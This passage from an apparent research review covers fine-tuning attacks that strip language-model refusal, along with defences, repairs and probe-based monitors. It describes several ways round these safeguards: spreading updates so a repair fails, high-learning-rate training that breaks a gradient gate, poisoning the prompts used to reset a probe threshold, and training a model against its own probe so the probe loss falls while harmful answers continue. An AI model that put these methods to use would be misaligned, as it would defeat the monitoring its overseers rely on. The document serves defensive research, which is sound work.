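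The loss couples harmfulness and refusal more weakly than its name suggests, because the model can satisfy each of the loss's two terms separately without making refusal depend on harmfulness. The two directions did move closer together in the trained layers, but a causal test would need to steer the trained model along the harmfulness direction and check whether refusal changes more than it did before training.

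On four kinds of jailbreak, HARC lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average harm score, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.43 to 0.09. Refusals of safe XSTest prompts also fell, from 10.9% to 3.5%. In Llama-3.1-70B, the average harm score fell from 0.62 to 0.06. Much of the benefit comes from the ordinary loss terms rather than the coupling terms. On the three jailbreaks that Chua and colleagues used to compare versions of the 8B model, the harm score was 0.49 for the original model, 0.23 after training without the coupling terms, and 0.12 after training with them.

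CodeAttack remained the hardest to stop, with a score of 0.35 before HARC and 0.29 after it. Chua and colleagues say the coupling loss gives almost no gradient on such prompts, because their hidden states are nearly at right angles to both directions. But the gradient of a cosine is largest at right angles:

$$\lVert\nabla_h \cos(h,v)\rVert = \frac{\sin\theta}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

A likelier explanation is that the training data contained no CodeAttack prompts, so the model never learned to treat them as harmful.

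Unlike Xie and colleagues, Chua and colleagues also tried a fine-tuning attack. They trained the protected Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests with harmful answers, and its resistance to attack fell back to the original level within roughly 160 examples. A model with only ordinary refusal training lost its protection about as quickly. The large improvement in resistance to prompt attacks therefore came with little or no extra protection against fine-tuning.

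They suggest that HARC is easy to undo because it changes only a small part of the hidden state, which an attacker can change back. This may be part of the reason, but ordinary refusal training, which doesn't target such a small part, failed at a similar point.

### Blocking harmful updates

Huang and colleagues aim to prevent harmful training examples from affecting the weights, rather than to strengthen refusal itself. They assume that users can train most of the released model but can't remove or alter one small component after the last layer.

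The component contains a fixed matrix $W$, built from directions that hidden states for harmful text barely use. It multiplies each hidden state $h$, written as a row, by a number that depends on $W$, and an inverse step then restores the original state:

$$y = (hWh^{\top})\,h, \qquad h = y\,(yWy^{\top})^{-1/3}$$

For harmful text, $hW$ is close to zero, and so is the gradient through the first step. Huang and colleagues conclude that this step blocks the update, but the inverse step cancels the effect. If $h$ is a single number instead of a vector, the first step is $y = wh^3$, with slope $3wh^2$, and the inverse has slope $1/(3wh^2)$. The slopes multiply to 1, so the gradient passes through unchanged. The same holds for vectors whenever the inverse exists.

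The practical version works because it adds an explicit gate that sets the gradient to zero when $\lVert hW\rVert/\lVert h\rVert$ is at or below a threshold. The component leaves the model's answers unchanged, so anyone who could delete it would recover the original, unprotected model. To prevent this, Huang and colleagues suggest encryption or merging the component with neighbouring computations, but they have explored merging only in a preliminary way.

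In the main test, harmful fine-tuning did not change attack success in any of the six combinations of model and dataset. The design guarantees this result, because Huang and colleagues set the gate's threshold high enough to block every harmful example in their reference data, and the attacker's examples came from that same data. With every example blocked, no training takes place. On BeaverTails, the threshold also blocked 21% of safe examples for Qwen and 31% for Llama, so some legitimate training would have no effect either.

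A harder test kept the threshold fixed while training Qwen3-14B on data unlike the reference data. The appendix describes the training data as benign, but the main text refers to harmful examples from outside the reference distribution.

| Learning rate | Safe examples let through | Harmful examples blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 79% | 100% |
| 0.00001 | 78% | 100% |
| 0.00004 | 59% | 100% |
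| 0.0003 | 100% | 0% |

At the highest learning rate, the gate stopped blocking anything. Its matrix and threshold stay fixed while training changes the layers before them, so the hidden states eventually move out of the blocked region. Similar drift can make a frozen probe miss harmful requests. If the data was in fact benign, an attacker could train on ordinary text at a high learning rate until the gate fails, then add the harmful examples.

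An attacker might not need to get past the gate. The gate can't block updates to the output matrix, which comes after it and turns the final hidden state into word probabilities. Huang and colleagues trained only layers before the gate.

The method also covers a limited range of harmful text. As the reference set grows, its hidden states use more directions, leaving fewer for $W$. No unused directions remained after 13 to 91 reference examples, depending on the model and dataset. Using the least active directions instead raised the limit to about 200 examples for Qwen on BeaverTails with no loss of safe training, but with 500 reference examples the gate let through only a little over 60% of safe examples.

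### Redundancy, coupling and removal

Redundant refusal directions protect against an attacker who suppresses one of them, but fine-tuning can weaken refusal without targeting each direction. The directions all produce refusals with similar wording, and training on compliant answers makes that wording less likely whichever direction produced it. Extra directions in earlier layers probably wouldn't stop the last-layer training that Lee and colleagues used to weaken refusal, though neither DeepRefusal nor the fail-closed models have been tested against it.

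Coupling has a better theoretical case against benign fine-tuning. In Cao and colleagues' models, this training left information about harm at the request's last token mostly intact, so refusal might survive too if it depended more strongly on that information. Harmful training can still break the link, as the HARC attack showed, but Chua and colleagues didn't test ordinary data. Training a HARC model and the original model on the same Alpaca examples would show whether coupling helps against benign fine-tuning. But if coupling makes the harm and refusal directions nearly the same, an attacker who removes one could weaken both, which is the kind of single target that redundancy is meant to avoid.

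Removing harmful knowledge is the only one of these strategies that takes away something an attacker needs. Undoing refusal can take as few as ten examples, but teaching a model chemistry or programming it lacks should take far more. But much harmful knowledge is also ordinary knowledge, and RepNoise's degenerate text suggests that removing one without the other is hard. Removal may also conflict with coupling, because HARC relies on the model recognising harmful text, which may be harder if the hidden states resemble noise.

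## Restoring refusal after fine-tuning

A company may discover that a model refuses too few harmful requests only after fine-tuning it or downloading someone else's fine-tuned version. Further safety training can restore refusal quickly, and ten examples were enough in Guo and colleagues' experiments. Other methods change the hidden states while the model runs or edit the weights, without further safety training.

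A repair is only useful if the model keeps what it learned from fine-tuning, because otherwise one could restore refusal by going back to the original model. The repaired model must also keep answering harmless requests.

### Adding the old direction while the model runs

The simplest repair steers the fine-tuned model by adding the original model's refusal direction $r$ to its hidden state $h$ at one or more layers. This unconditional steering pushes every request towards refusal, including harmless ones. Conditional steering adds the push, with strength $\lambda$, only if a harmfulness score $s(h)$ reaches a threshold $\tau$:

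$$h \leftarrow h + \lambda\, g(h)\, r, \qquad g(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s(h) \ge \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Lee and colleagues tried unconditional steering on their attacked models at four strengths and in several bands of layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best setting raised refusal of harmful requests to only 37%, compared with 92% in the original model. In Qwen, one setting raised it to 98%, almost the original rate, but the model also refused 66% of plainly harmless prompts, none of which the original had refused.

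SafetyLock, a method from Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Locking Down the Finetuned LLMs Safety*, was more successful. It steers individual attention heads instead of the whole residual stream:

1. Run pairs of safe and unsafe answers through the original model and record the output of every head.
2. Train a linear classifier on each head's outputs, and keep the heads with the most accurate classifiers (24 in Llama 3 8B).
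3. For each of these heads, subtract the average output for unsafe answers from the average for safe ones, using the last few tokens of each answer. This gives a direction $\theta$.
4. In the fine-tuned model, add $\alpha\sigma\theta$ to the head's output at every token, where $\sigma$ measures how much the head's activations vary along $\theta$ and $\alpha$ sets the strength.

The added vector is the same for every prompt, so a developer can store it once in the model's bias terms. The table shows attack success on AdvBench before and after this repair.

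| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Mistral Large 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 49%, 0.2% | 45%, 3.3% | 81%, 17% |
| A new identity | 38%, 5.2% | 9.4%, 1.7% | 83%, 10% |
| Alpaca | 43%, 0.2% | 21%, 1.2% | 19%, 1.8% |

The side effects were small. The share of 500 Alpaca instructions that got a normal answer fell from 99.4% to 98.1%, and accuracy on an arithmetic test fell from 86.3% to 85.6%. But Alpaca instructions rarely sound dangerous, so they are an easy test of over-refusal.

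It isn't clear why this worked so much better than Lee and colleagues' steering, because the two studies used different attacks and added different directions at different places in the model. Steering attention heads may help the repair transfer between models fine-tuned from the same base, since *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024) reports that such models share many of the heads that matter for safety.

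### Acting only on harmful content

In theory, conditional steering should avoid most unnecessary refusals. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five public versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. Unconditional steering raised the refusal rate on 1,000 ordinary Alpaca instructions by an average of 94 percentage points, and a conditional method called CAST raised it by 62. A trigger that fires on most ordinary instructions isn't separating harmful requests from harmless ones, so poor settings may explain much of CAST's result. The comparison also omits how much refusal of harmful requests each method restored.

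A harmfulness signal can also stop an answer instead of steering it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) interrupts the model at regular intervals while it writes and inserts the template tokens that normally open the model's turn. It then applies a linear probe to the hidden state at those tokens and ends the answer if the probe detects harm.

They tested this on Gemma 2 9B by supplying the first 100 tokens of a harmful answer for the model to continue. The probe still stopped more than 99% of these answers after 1,000 steps of training on Alpaca, and about 90% after training on harmful data. By comparison, a version of Gemma trained to refuse partway through an answer went from stopping 90% to stopping 10% after only 50 steps on Alpaca. However, the learning rate was a twentieth of the one Lee and colleagues used, so the fine-tuning may have changed the model less.

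False alarms were rare, with the probe flagging 0.4% of safe XSTest prompts in the original Gemma. The method doesn't change the model's weights, so it can reduce task performance only by cutting off an answer. Its main drawback is that the user may see some harmful text before the probe detects it.

*HyperSafe* (2026) adds a small network to the fine-tuned model, increasing its parameter count by 3–4%. Fine-tuning had raised the rate of harmful answers from 1–5% to 19–31%, and the added network lowered it to below 1% on 12 datasets. Task accuracy changed by at most one point, but it doesn't measure whether the model refuses harmless requests that sound alarming.

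### Writing the push into the weights

Chhabra and colleagues' own method, SPECTRA, makes the push depend on the request without a separate trigger. It edits the attention and MLP matrices that write to the residual stream at one layer. For a matrix $W$ with input $x$ and original output $h = Wx$, the edit is

$$W' = W + \alpha\, r r^{\top}\Pi W, \qquad W'x = h + \alpha\,(r^{\top}\Pi h)\, r.$$

Here $\Pi$ keeps only the main directions of the matrix's outputs on harmful prompts. The edit amplifies whatever refusal signal is already in the matrix's output, so it should change little on harmless requests, where that signal is weak. For the same reason, it can't help if fine-tuning has removed the signal completely, and it pushes the model away from refusal if $r^{\top}\Pi h$ is negative.

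SPECTRA helped Gemma most. In the finance version of Gemma, it cut attack success from 21% to 0% on plain AdvBench requests and from 72% to 7% on harmful finance requests. In the finance version of Llama 2, it cut attack success on harmful finance requests only from 8.5% to 7.1%. All three Llama versions already refused every plain AdvBench request before the repair, so the Llama results mainly concern jailbreaks and specialist requests.

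Refusals of ordinary instructions rose by at most 1.3 points. Scores in each model's own field fell by at most about two points, and the largest loss on a general test was five points, for the finance version of Gemma on BoolQ. The over-refusal test was again easy, because its instructions came from Alpaca, also the source of the harmless prompts used to find the refusal direction.

### When an old direction still works

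Most of these methods use a direction from the original model in a model whose weights have changed. This works only if the later layers still respond to that direction. Let $m(h)$ be the fine-tuned model's margin between refusal and compliance, given the hidden state $h$ at the steered layer. For a small push along the old direction $r_0$,

$$m(h + \lambda r_0) - m(h) \approx \lambda\, r_0 \cdot \nabla_h m(h).$$

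The later layers respond most strongly to changes along the gradient $\nabla_h m(h)$. If $r_0$ has a large enough component in that direction, steering along $r_0$ can restore refusal even when harmful requests no longer activate $r_0$ on their own.

This account fits Lee and colleagues' patching results, in which patching in the original model's hidden states restored refusal from the middle layers onwards. After the attack that froze the first 18 layers, patches at layers 18 to 24 failed, and adding a direction from the original model there would probably fail too.

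A push along the old refusal direction has less effect if fine-tuning has rotated the direction that the later layers respond to. Suppose, as an invented example, that this direction has turned by 60 degrees, that the model refuses if the projection onto the new direction is at least 2, and that a harmful request starts at −1. A push of length 3 along the old direction adds only $3\cos 60^\circ = 1.5$ along the new one, half of what the developer intended, so the projection reaches 0.5 and the model still doesn't refuse. The push also moves the hidden state by $3\sin 60^\circ \approx 2.6$ at right angles to the new direction.

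| Push | Part along the new direction | Sideways movement | Final projection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 along the old direction | 1.5 | 2.6 | 0.5 | Answers |
| 6 along the old direction | 3 | 5.2 | 2 | Refuses |
| 3 along the new direction | 3 | 0 | 2 | Refuses |

Doubling the push along the old direction makes up for the rotation, but the larger sideways movement could disturb other things the model computes. A small rotation matters much less, because at 20 degrees the old direction still delivers 94% of the intended push.

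If fine-tuning has rotated the refusal direction a lot, a developer can extract a new one from the fine-tuned model. But if that model rarely refuses, the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless requests may reflect the content of the requests more than refusal. The developer should therefore check that adding the new direction causes refusals.

Chhabra and colleagues found that the old direction worked better in a medical version of Llama 2. They tested both directions with GCG, an automated jailbreak that searches for text to append to a request. GCG succeeded 31% of the time without steering, 25% with the new direction written into the weights, and 4% with the old direction at the same layer. However, the old direction came from the template's last token and the new one from four tokens earlier. The new direction hardly distinguished harmful from harmless requests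 at the last token, so the token position could explain the difference.

The developer can also use a Procrustes fit to find the rotation $Q$ from the old hidden states to the new ones, then steer with $Qr_0$. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) applied this method to models with different architectures. Removing the rotated refusal direction raised attack success in every non-transformer model tested, while removing a random direction rotated the same way had much less effect. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) fitted a more flexible map between the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. A direction mapped from one model to the other had the same effect as one found directly in the second model.

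Those experiments removed refusal, so they don't show that a mapped direction can restore it after fine-tuning. But they suggest that mapping can work despite larger differences than fine-tuning usually causes.

Without a map, transfer between related models is less reliable. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) moved steering vectors that improve mathematical reasoning between versions of the same model. Vectors from the instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B gave the base version 28% of the gain it got from its own vectors. Vectors from the maths version of Qwen2.5-7B made the instruct version worse.

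### Projecting the update: Safe LoRA

*Safe LoRA* (2024) introduced an early repair that edits the fine-tuning update itself. For each matrix that LoRA changed, it compares the update $\Delta W$ with the difference between the aligned model's weights and the base model's. In the main version that Lee and colleagues tested, the calculation is

$$V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{base}}, \qquad C = \frac{VV^{\top}}{\sigma_1(V)^2}, \qquad \Delta W \leftarrow C\,\Delta W \ \text{ if } \cos(\Delta W, C\,\Delta W) < \tau,$$

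where $\sigma_1(V)$ is the largest singular value of $V$. The repair needs no training data. In the original tests on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, it reduced harmful answers after malicious or mixed training while preserving task performance.

$C$ mostly shrinks the update, although people call it a projection. If $V$ has singular values of 10, 5 and 1, $C$ keeps 100%, 25% and 1% of the update along the corresponding directions. Lee and colleagues therefore compared $C$ with a control that shrank each matrix's update to the same size without changing its direction. The table shows refusal rates for Llama-3.1-8B after training on only harmful data.

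| Repair | Share of the update's size left | Refusal after training all seven matrices per layer | Refusal after training attention only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Projection, $\tau = 0.7$ | 17–31% | 52–80% | 6–12% |
| Projection, $\tau = 1$ | 8–17% | 88–96% | 80–94% |
| Plain shrinking | 8–17% | 48–78% | 28–70% |

The projection did more than shrink the update, but shrinking alone restored much of the refusal. The strongest setting removed at least 83% of the update's size, which could also remove much of what a customer wanted the model to learn. Experiments that train only on harmful data can't measure that loss.

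*You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) later found that Safe LoRA made a poor trade-off between safety and knowledge. Safe LoRA lowered the attack success rate by about a quarter, to 54%, and the resulting model had a knowledge score of 66. An adapter trained on a mixture of task and safety data had an attack success rate of 2% and a knowledge score of 88. However, the Safe LoRA test used a pre-trained base model, which had no refusal training to protect, so it was a harder case than the one Safe LoRA was designed for.

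*CSULoRA* (2026) keeps the part of the update that agrees with the alignment difference and gradually shrinks the rest. The paper acknowledges that this difference is only a proxy for safety and may include unrelated learning. This fits Ponkshe and colleagues' finding that alignment directions also affect maths ability.

These tests don't measure over-refusal. A related method, *SafeMERGE* (2025), merges selected layers of the fine-tuned model with those of a safer one. In Chhabra and colleagues' comparison, it raised refusals of ordinary instructions by 11 to 19 points.

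### Removing the update's largest directions

Lee and colleagues also tested a repair that needs only the original and fine-tuned weights. A singular value decomposition splits each matrix's update into separate parts, ordered from largest to smallest:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

The repair removes the top two directions of the update and keeps the rest. After short harmful training of the attention matrices, it restored refusal to between 76% and 100% in Llama, Tulu, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen. Removing two random directions never raised refusal above 26%, but it also removed less of the update, so the comparison doesn't show that the top two directions are specific to refusal.

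The repair also worked on other sets of harmful requests and didn't make the models overcautious. The table gives average refusal rates over 12 runs on Llama, Tulu and OLMo-2-7B.

| Model | AdvBench | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | Safe XSTest prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.5% | 88.2% | 93.8% | 3.5% |
| After the attack | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Repaired | 94.0% | 81.3% | 81.8% | 0.8% |

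Ordinary changes to the training made the repair less effective. In Llama-3.1-8B, the repair recovered 99% of the original refusal rate after the short attention-only training, 74% when training covered all seven matrices in each layer, and 35% when training ran for eight epochs instead of three.

The likely reason is that longer training enlarged the part of the update that the repair leaves in place. Between one and eight epochs, the top two directions' share of the update's squared size rose from 50% to 60%, but the average size of the whole update more than tripled, from 0.20 to 0.70. So the part left after the repair grew from about 0.14 to 0.44, which may have been enough to suppress refusal by itself.

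An attacker who knew about the repair defeated it by spreading the fine-tuning update more evenly over many directions, and the repaired model still refused nothing. The Safe LoRA-style projection restored refusal to 94–98% after the same attack. Simply shrinking the update worked equally well, perhaps because the spread-out update was small to begin with.

Lee and colleagues then tried to predict when the repair would fail. They measured how evenly each update was spread and set an alarm threshold using 75 harmless fine-tuning runs. The alarm caught all three of the deliberately spread attacks but only 3 of 14 failures overall. Ten of the missed failures came from ordinary harmful training, so the repair can fail even when an update's spread looks normal.

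They measured how removing directions affected task performance, using training data that was 5%, 15% or 35% harmful. Removing four directions restored refusal to 98–100% in all nine runs, without increasing over-refusal. To estimate the loss in task performance, they removed the smallest number of directions that repaired each model. The repaired models kept 98% of their gains from training when measured by the probability they gave to reference answers, but only 28% when measured by the overlap between their own answers and the reference answers. The second measure is closer to what a customer would see, although it came from just 50 answers. The smallest number of directions that worked varied between runs, and the update's singular values didn't predict it.

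### Adding a safety vector to the weights

*Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (2024) introduced RESTA, which adds to the fine-tuned model instead of undoing part of the fine-tuning. A safety vector $s$ is the difference between the weights of a safe model and an unsafe one. With $W_0$ as the original weights, the repaired weights are

$$W = W_0 + \Delta W + \gamma s,$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength. RESTA can also thin out $\Delta W$ first by dropping some of its entries at random and enlarging the others to compensate, a method called DARE.

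In fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, RESTA lowered the average share of unsafe answers from 33.6% to 12.2% after training with small adapters, and from 22.2% to 4.3% after full fine-tuning. The paper reports little or no loss of task performance. But RESTA's addition applies to every request, as unconditional steering does, so the drop could come partly from a general increase in refusals, including refusals of harmless requests.

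In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) turn a safety direction from the original model into a small weight update that a user can attach to any model fine-tuned from that original, and remove again. They point out that the published tests of SafetyLock and RESTA used models that the methods' developers had fine-tuned themselves. Because a company that downloads a model often doesn't know how it was trained, Han and Takahashi tested their repair on public models.

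Eight public derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored an average of 4.9 points lower on safety than the original, and the repair raised their average score by 8.5 points. It had little effect on over-refusal or general ability, so it didn't recover the 9.5 points of general ability that the derivatives had lost on average.

The group includes the pre-trained base model, which never had the original's safety training. Without it, the average safety loss is 3.1 points. Another of the eight models was 6.2 points safer than the original even before the repair. The repair therefore makes models more cautious in general and doesn't measure or reverse what each one lost. In a second group, based on Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuning had mainly increased over-refusal, and the trade-off between safety and helpfulness was sharper.

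## Monitoring fine-tuned models with probes from the original

A developer who has a harmfulness probe for the original model can keep using it after fine-tuning. During deployment, the probe can flag harmful requests as they arrive so that the system can block the answer. The developer can also audit a fine-tuned model before release by running stored harmful requests through it and applying the probe to the hidden states, without generating or judging any answers. Both uses require little extra computation, because the model computes the hidden states anyway and a linear probe needs only one dot product per score.

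A monitor that flags harmful requests should read the request's tokens, where the harmfulness signal survived fine-tuning in all of Cao and colleagues' models. An audit of whether a model still refuses should read the last token of the chat template instead, because the signal in the request looks the same whether or not the model refuses. Cao and colleagues could use that last token to rank fine-tuned versions of the same model.

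### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues built a monitor called Latent Guard from the clusters they had found at the request's last token. It checks whether a request's hidden state $h$ is closer to the centre of the refused harmful requests, $c_1$, or the centre of the accepted harmless ones, $c_0$. If the harmful centre is closer, the system can cut off the model's response. If "closer" means ordinary distance, this rule is a linear probe:

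$$\lVert h - c_1\rVert^2 < \lVert h - c_0\rVert^2 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad (c_1 - c_0)\cdot h > \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\lVert c_1\rVert^2 - \lVert c_0\rVert^2\big)$$

The weights are the difference in means, and the threshold is halfway between the two centres.

Latent Guard was about as accurate as the guard model Llama Guard 3 8B, or better, on requests that the chat models had handled wrongly. These were successful jailbreaks, plain harmful requests the models had answered, and harmless requests they had refused. For Qwen2, Latent Guard classified 75% of the jailbreaks that use persuasion correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard.

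The persuasion prompts are all harmful, so a guard that flagged everything would score 100% on them. The harmless requests show whether a guard flags too much, and Zhao and colleagues report that Latent Guard did especially well on those too. But the model had wrongly refused these requests, so the result doesn't show how often Latent Guard would flag harmless requests in ordinary traffic.

*LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, 2026) also reports an advantage for internal states. SIREN, a detector that uses them, generalised better to unseen benchmarks than guard models that write out their verdicts, and needed less computation.

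Zhao and colleagues describe Latent Guard as robust to harmful fine-tuning, because the harmfulness signal hardly changed. But its threshold depends on the original model's centres, so it could fail if fine-tuning shifts all the hidden states. Lee and colleagues saw this kind of failure after harmful fine-tuning, though they read the hidden state at the template's last token.

### Probes that survive a rotation

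Tsatsos fitted probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model trained on text written by DeepSeek-R1. In the successors, the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. Yet the probes' AUROC changed little on prompts from two tests of over-refusal, by −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and by −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench. The size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUROC.

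The rotation wasn't specific to safety either. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", and training on DeepSeek-R1's text turned them about as much as the safety direction. So an auditor who finds that the safety direction has turned by 30 degrees can't conclude that training affected safety in particular.

Duan found much larger losses than Tsatsos, using four kinds of probe on two chat models. After LoRA training, 43% of the probes had lost at least 0.05 in AUROC. New probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so most of the information was still in the models. The choice of tokens may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Duan probed the end of the chat template, where Cao and colleagues found most of the change, while Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of plain prompts.

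Tsatsos also found that on the base models, the probes at their default threshold flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are not. On the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's text, the same probes flagged 38% to 68%, even though AUROC had hardly changed.

### A threshold that no longer fits

Shire and Kim set each probe's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with its successor without changing the probe or threshold. In the worst case, the change from Mistral 7B's base version to its chat version, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. At those rates, a service with 100,000 harmless requests a day would go from about 1,000 daily false alarms to about 15,000.

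The table shows this case and four others. The second column is the new false-positive rate divided by the old one, averaged over many random splits of the data, so the first value differs slightly from 15.12 divided by 1.01.

| Change of model | False-positive ratio | Harmful prompts caught: before, after | AUROC: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to chat | 17.4 | 40%, 79% | 0.917, 0.911 |
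| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41%, 68% | 0.920, 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 37%, 43% | 0.909, 0.913 |
| Mistral 7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74%, 37% | 0.978, 0.973 |
| Tulu 3 8B, last training stage | 0.9 | 83%, 81% | 0.987, 0.987 |

The two Mistral updates caused opposite failures. After the first, the probe caught more harmful prompts but overwhelmed the operator with false alarms. After the second, it missed half of the harmful prompts it used to catch, and the operator would have seen only a drop in alarms, which would have looked like an improvement. AUROC fell by about 0.005 in both cases, so the operator couldn't have used it to detect a problem or tell the two failures apart.

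Large changes were more common when a base model became a chat model than when one chat model replaced another. But Shire and Kim used plain text for the first group and a chat template for most of the second, so the format could explain some of the difference.

They also fine-tuned the base version of Mistral 7B with LoRA. After 25 steps, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target when training on Alpaca and 21 times its target when training on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. Safety training seems to have moved harmless prompts towards the probe's harmful side, so a developer who repairs a model with safety data should recheck the monitor afterwards. The error was largest at 25 steps and smaller at 100 and 400.

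### Resetting the threshold and realigning the states

The simplest fix is to run a stored set of harmless prompts through the updated model and choose a new probe threshold that flags 1% of them. This needs no new labels and leaves the probe itself unchanged. In Shire and Kim's nine comparisons that started from a base model, it brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

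Resetting the threshold controls false alarms but doesn't guarantee detection. After the first Mistral update in the table, the probe with its new threshold caught 35% of harmful prompts, compared with 40% before the update. The stored prompts must also resemble the traffic being monitored. Tsatsos chose a threshold that caught 90% of unsafe XSTest prompts, but it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

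A few harmful prompts among the stored ones can raise the new threshold so much that the monitor misses most harmful prompts. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the rule allows ten scores at or above the threshold. If an attacker adds the ten harmful prompts with the highest scores, they account for all ten, and the threshold is set above every harmless prompt's score. In Shire and Kim's test of this attack, the monitor caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

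Resetting the threshold with live traffic instead of stored prompts is risky because the harmful share of traffic can change. Shire and Kim set the new threshold to flag the same share of recent requests as the old one had. When the harmful share rose from 1% to 5%, the monitor caught only 21% to 23% of harmful prompts in seven of the nine comparisons.

The other repair is realignment, which uses unlabelled prompts to map the new hidden states back to the old ones, as with the Procrustes fit described earlier, and then applies the original probe. In Duan's tests, realignment repaired all 111 stale probes. The criterion was lenient, since a probe counted as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUROC or ended above 0.70, but harmfulness probes recovered their original AUROC in full.

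Even after realignment, the old threshold often gave the wrong false-positive rate. Shire and Kim applied realignment to 27 updates, including their own fine-tuned models. The false-positive rate was off its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 with a regression map, and in 13 with a Procrustes fit, including the six mentioned earlier. One likely reason is that a regression map predicts states closer to the average than the real ones, which changes how many scores reach an extreme threshold. Realignment can restore a damaged ranking, but the developer must still reset the threshold afterwards.

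### Training a model against its own probe

The updates so far weren't designed to affect the probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained models to lower their own harmfulness scores. The models were Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 and a copy of Llama 3 8B without its refusal direction, and both usually answered harmful requests. At each step, the model wrote answers, and a probe with weights $w$ and offset $b$ scored the hidden state $h_t$ at each answer token. With $T$ as the number of answer tokens, the loss was

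$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\max\big(0,\; 1 + w\cdot h_t + b\big),$$

plus a penalty for changing the model's answers to ordinary requests.

For every token with a score above −1, the gradient of its term with respect to $h_t$ is the same vector, $w$. The model can therefore reduce the loss by moving all its hidden states in the direction $-w$, whatever it writes. For example, suppose harmful answers score 2 on average and harmless ones −2. A shift of −4 changes these averages to −2 and −6. The probe now classifies both kinds as harmless, although their averages still differ by 4.

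With a frozen probe, the scores of harmful and harmless answers fell together, so harmful answers crossed the fixed boundary even though the two classes stayed separable. The probe loss fell to zero, but the models kept giving harmful answers.

The researchers compared this with two other schemes, in which they refitted the probe on labelled examples after every step. The table gives results for a single linear probe. The last column gives the AUROC of a new probe fitted after training, at its best layer.

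| Probe during training | After each step | Harmful answers | New probe's AUROC: Mistral, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 0.88, 0.89 |
| Frozen | No change | Still common | 0.88, 0.90 |
| Updated | Refitted from its current weights | Much less harmful | 0.87, 0.90 |
| Retrained | Refitted from scratch | Similar to updated | 0.88, 0.90 |

Refitting works because the boundary moves with the shift. In the invented example, the new boundary would be at −4, and harmful answers would again be on the wrong side of it. Training could then keep lowering the loss only by changing what the model writes.

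Some of the answers changed in ways a developer would not want. The best models trained with updated probes explicitly refused in at most 1% of their responses. One of these models answered a request for a bomb tutorial with a recipe for a chicken dish it called a "bomb", and Mistral often produced broken text.

The paper concludes that training against probes doesn't necessarily make a model harder to monitor. The evidence supports this for a developer who has labelled data and can fit a new probe, but not for one who keeps the original probe, because the directions of the updated and retrained probes rotated by up to about 90 degrees during training. The AUROC values in the table were also measured on answers from an existing dataset, so they don't show how well a new probe would detect harm in the trained model's own answers.

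An attacker who knows a company's probe could train against it, though ordinary customers don't. Shire and Kim tested this by training updates to lower the probe's scores for one category of harm while leaving other scores alone. For one of the three categories they targeted, three of five attempts cut detection by at least ten percentage points, and neither an AUROC check nor an estimate of the false-positive rate detected the change. Testing the probe on a secret set of 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category revealed all three successful attempts. However, Shire and Kim designed that check after seeing the attack's results, and no attacker tried to evade it.

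### A procedure for fine-tuned models

A developer could combine these results as follows:

1. **Fit two probes on the original model.** One reads the request's last token, or an average over the request, and flags requests. The other reads the template's last token and is only for audits. The training requests should come from several sources and end with the same punctuation.
2. **Store test prompts.** These should include harmless requests from the monitor's real users, some that sound alarming, and harmful requests in every category that matters. Nobody who supplies training data or model updates should be able to read or change them.
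3. **Count false alarms after every update.** In Shire and Kim's tests, rescoring the stored harmless prompts detected 94% of the cases where the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved. A check based on AUROC detected 2%.
4. **Reset the threshold if the rate has moved.** More prompts give a more reliable threshold. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%. With 5,000, the range narrows to about 0.7% to 1.3%.
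5. **Measure detection at the new threshold, separately for each category.** If it has fallen, the developer can realign the states or fit a new probe, then reset the threshold again.
6. **Audit at the template's last token.** The developer should compare the result only with other versions of the same model, and generate answers to a sample of harmful requests before release.

A good detection rate is not evidence that a model is safe to run without the monitor. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), three models, each fine-tuned on 300 harmful examples, complied with most harmful requests, even though probes at the prompt's final token could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

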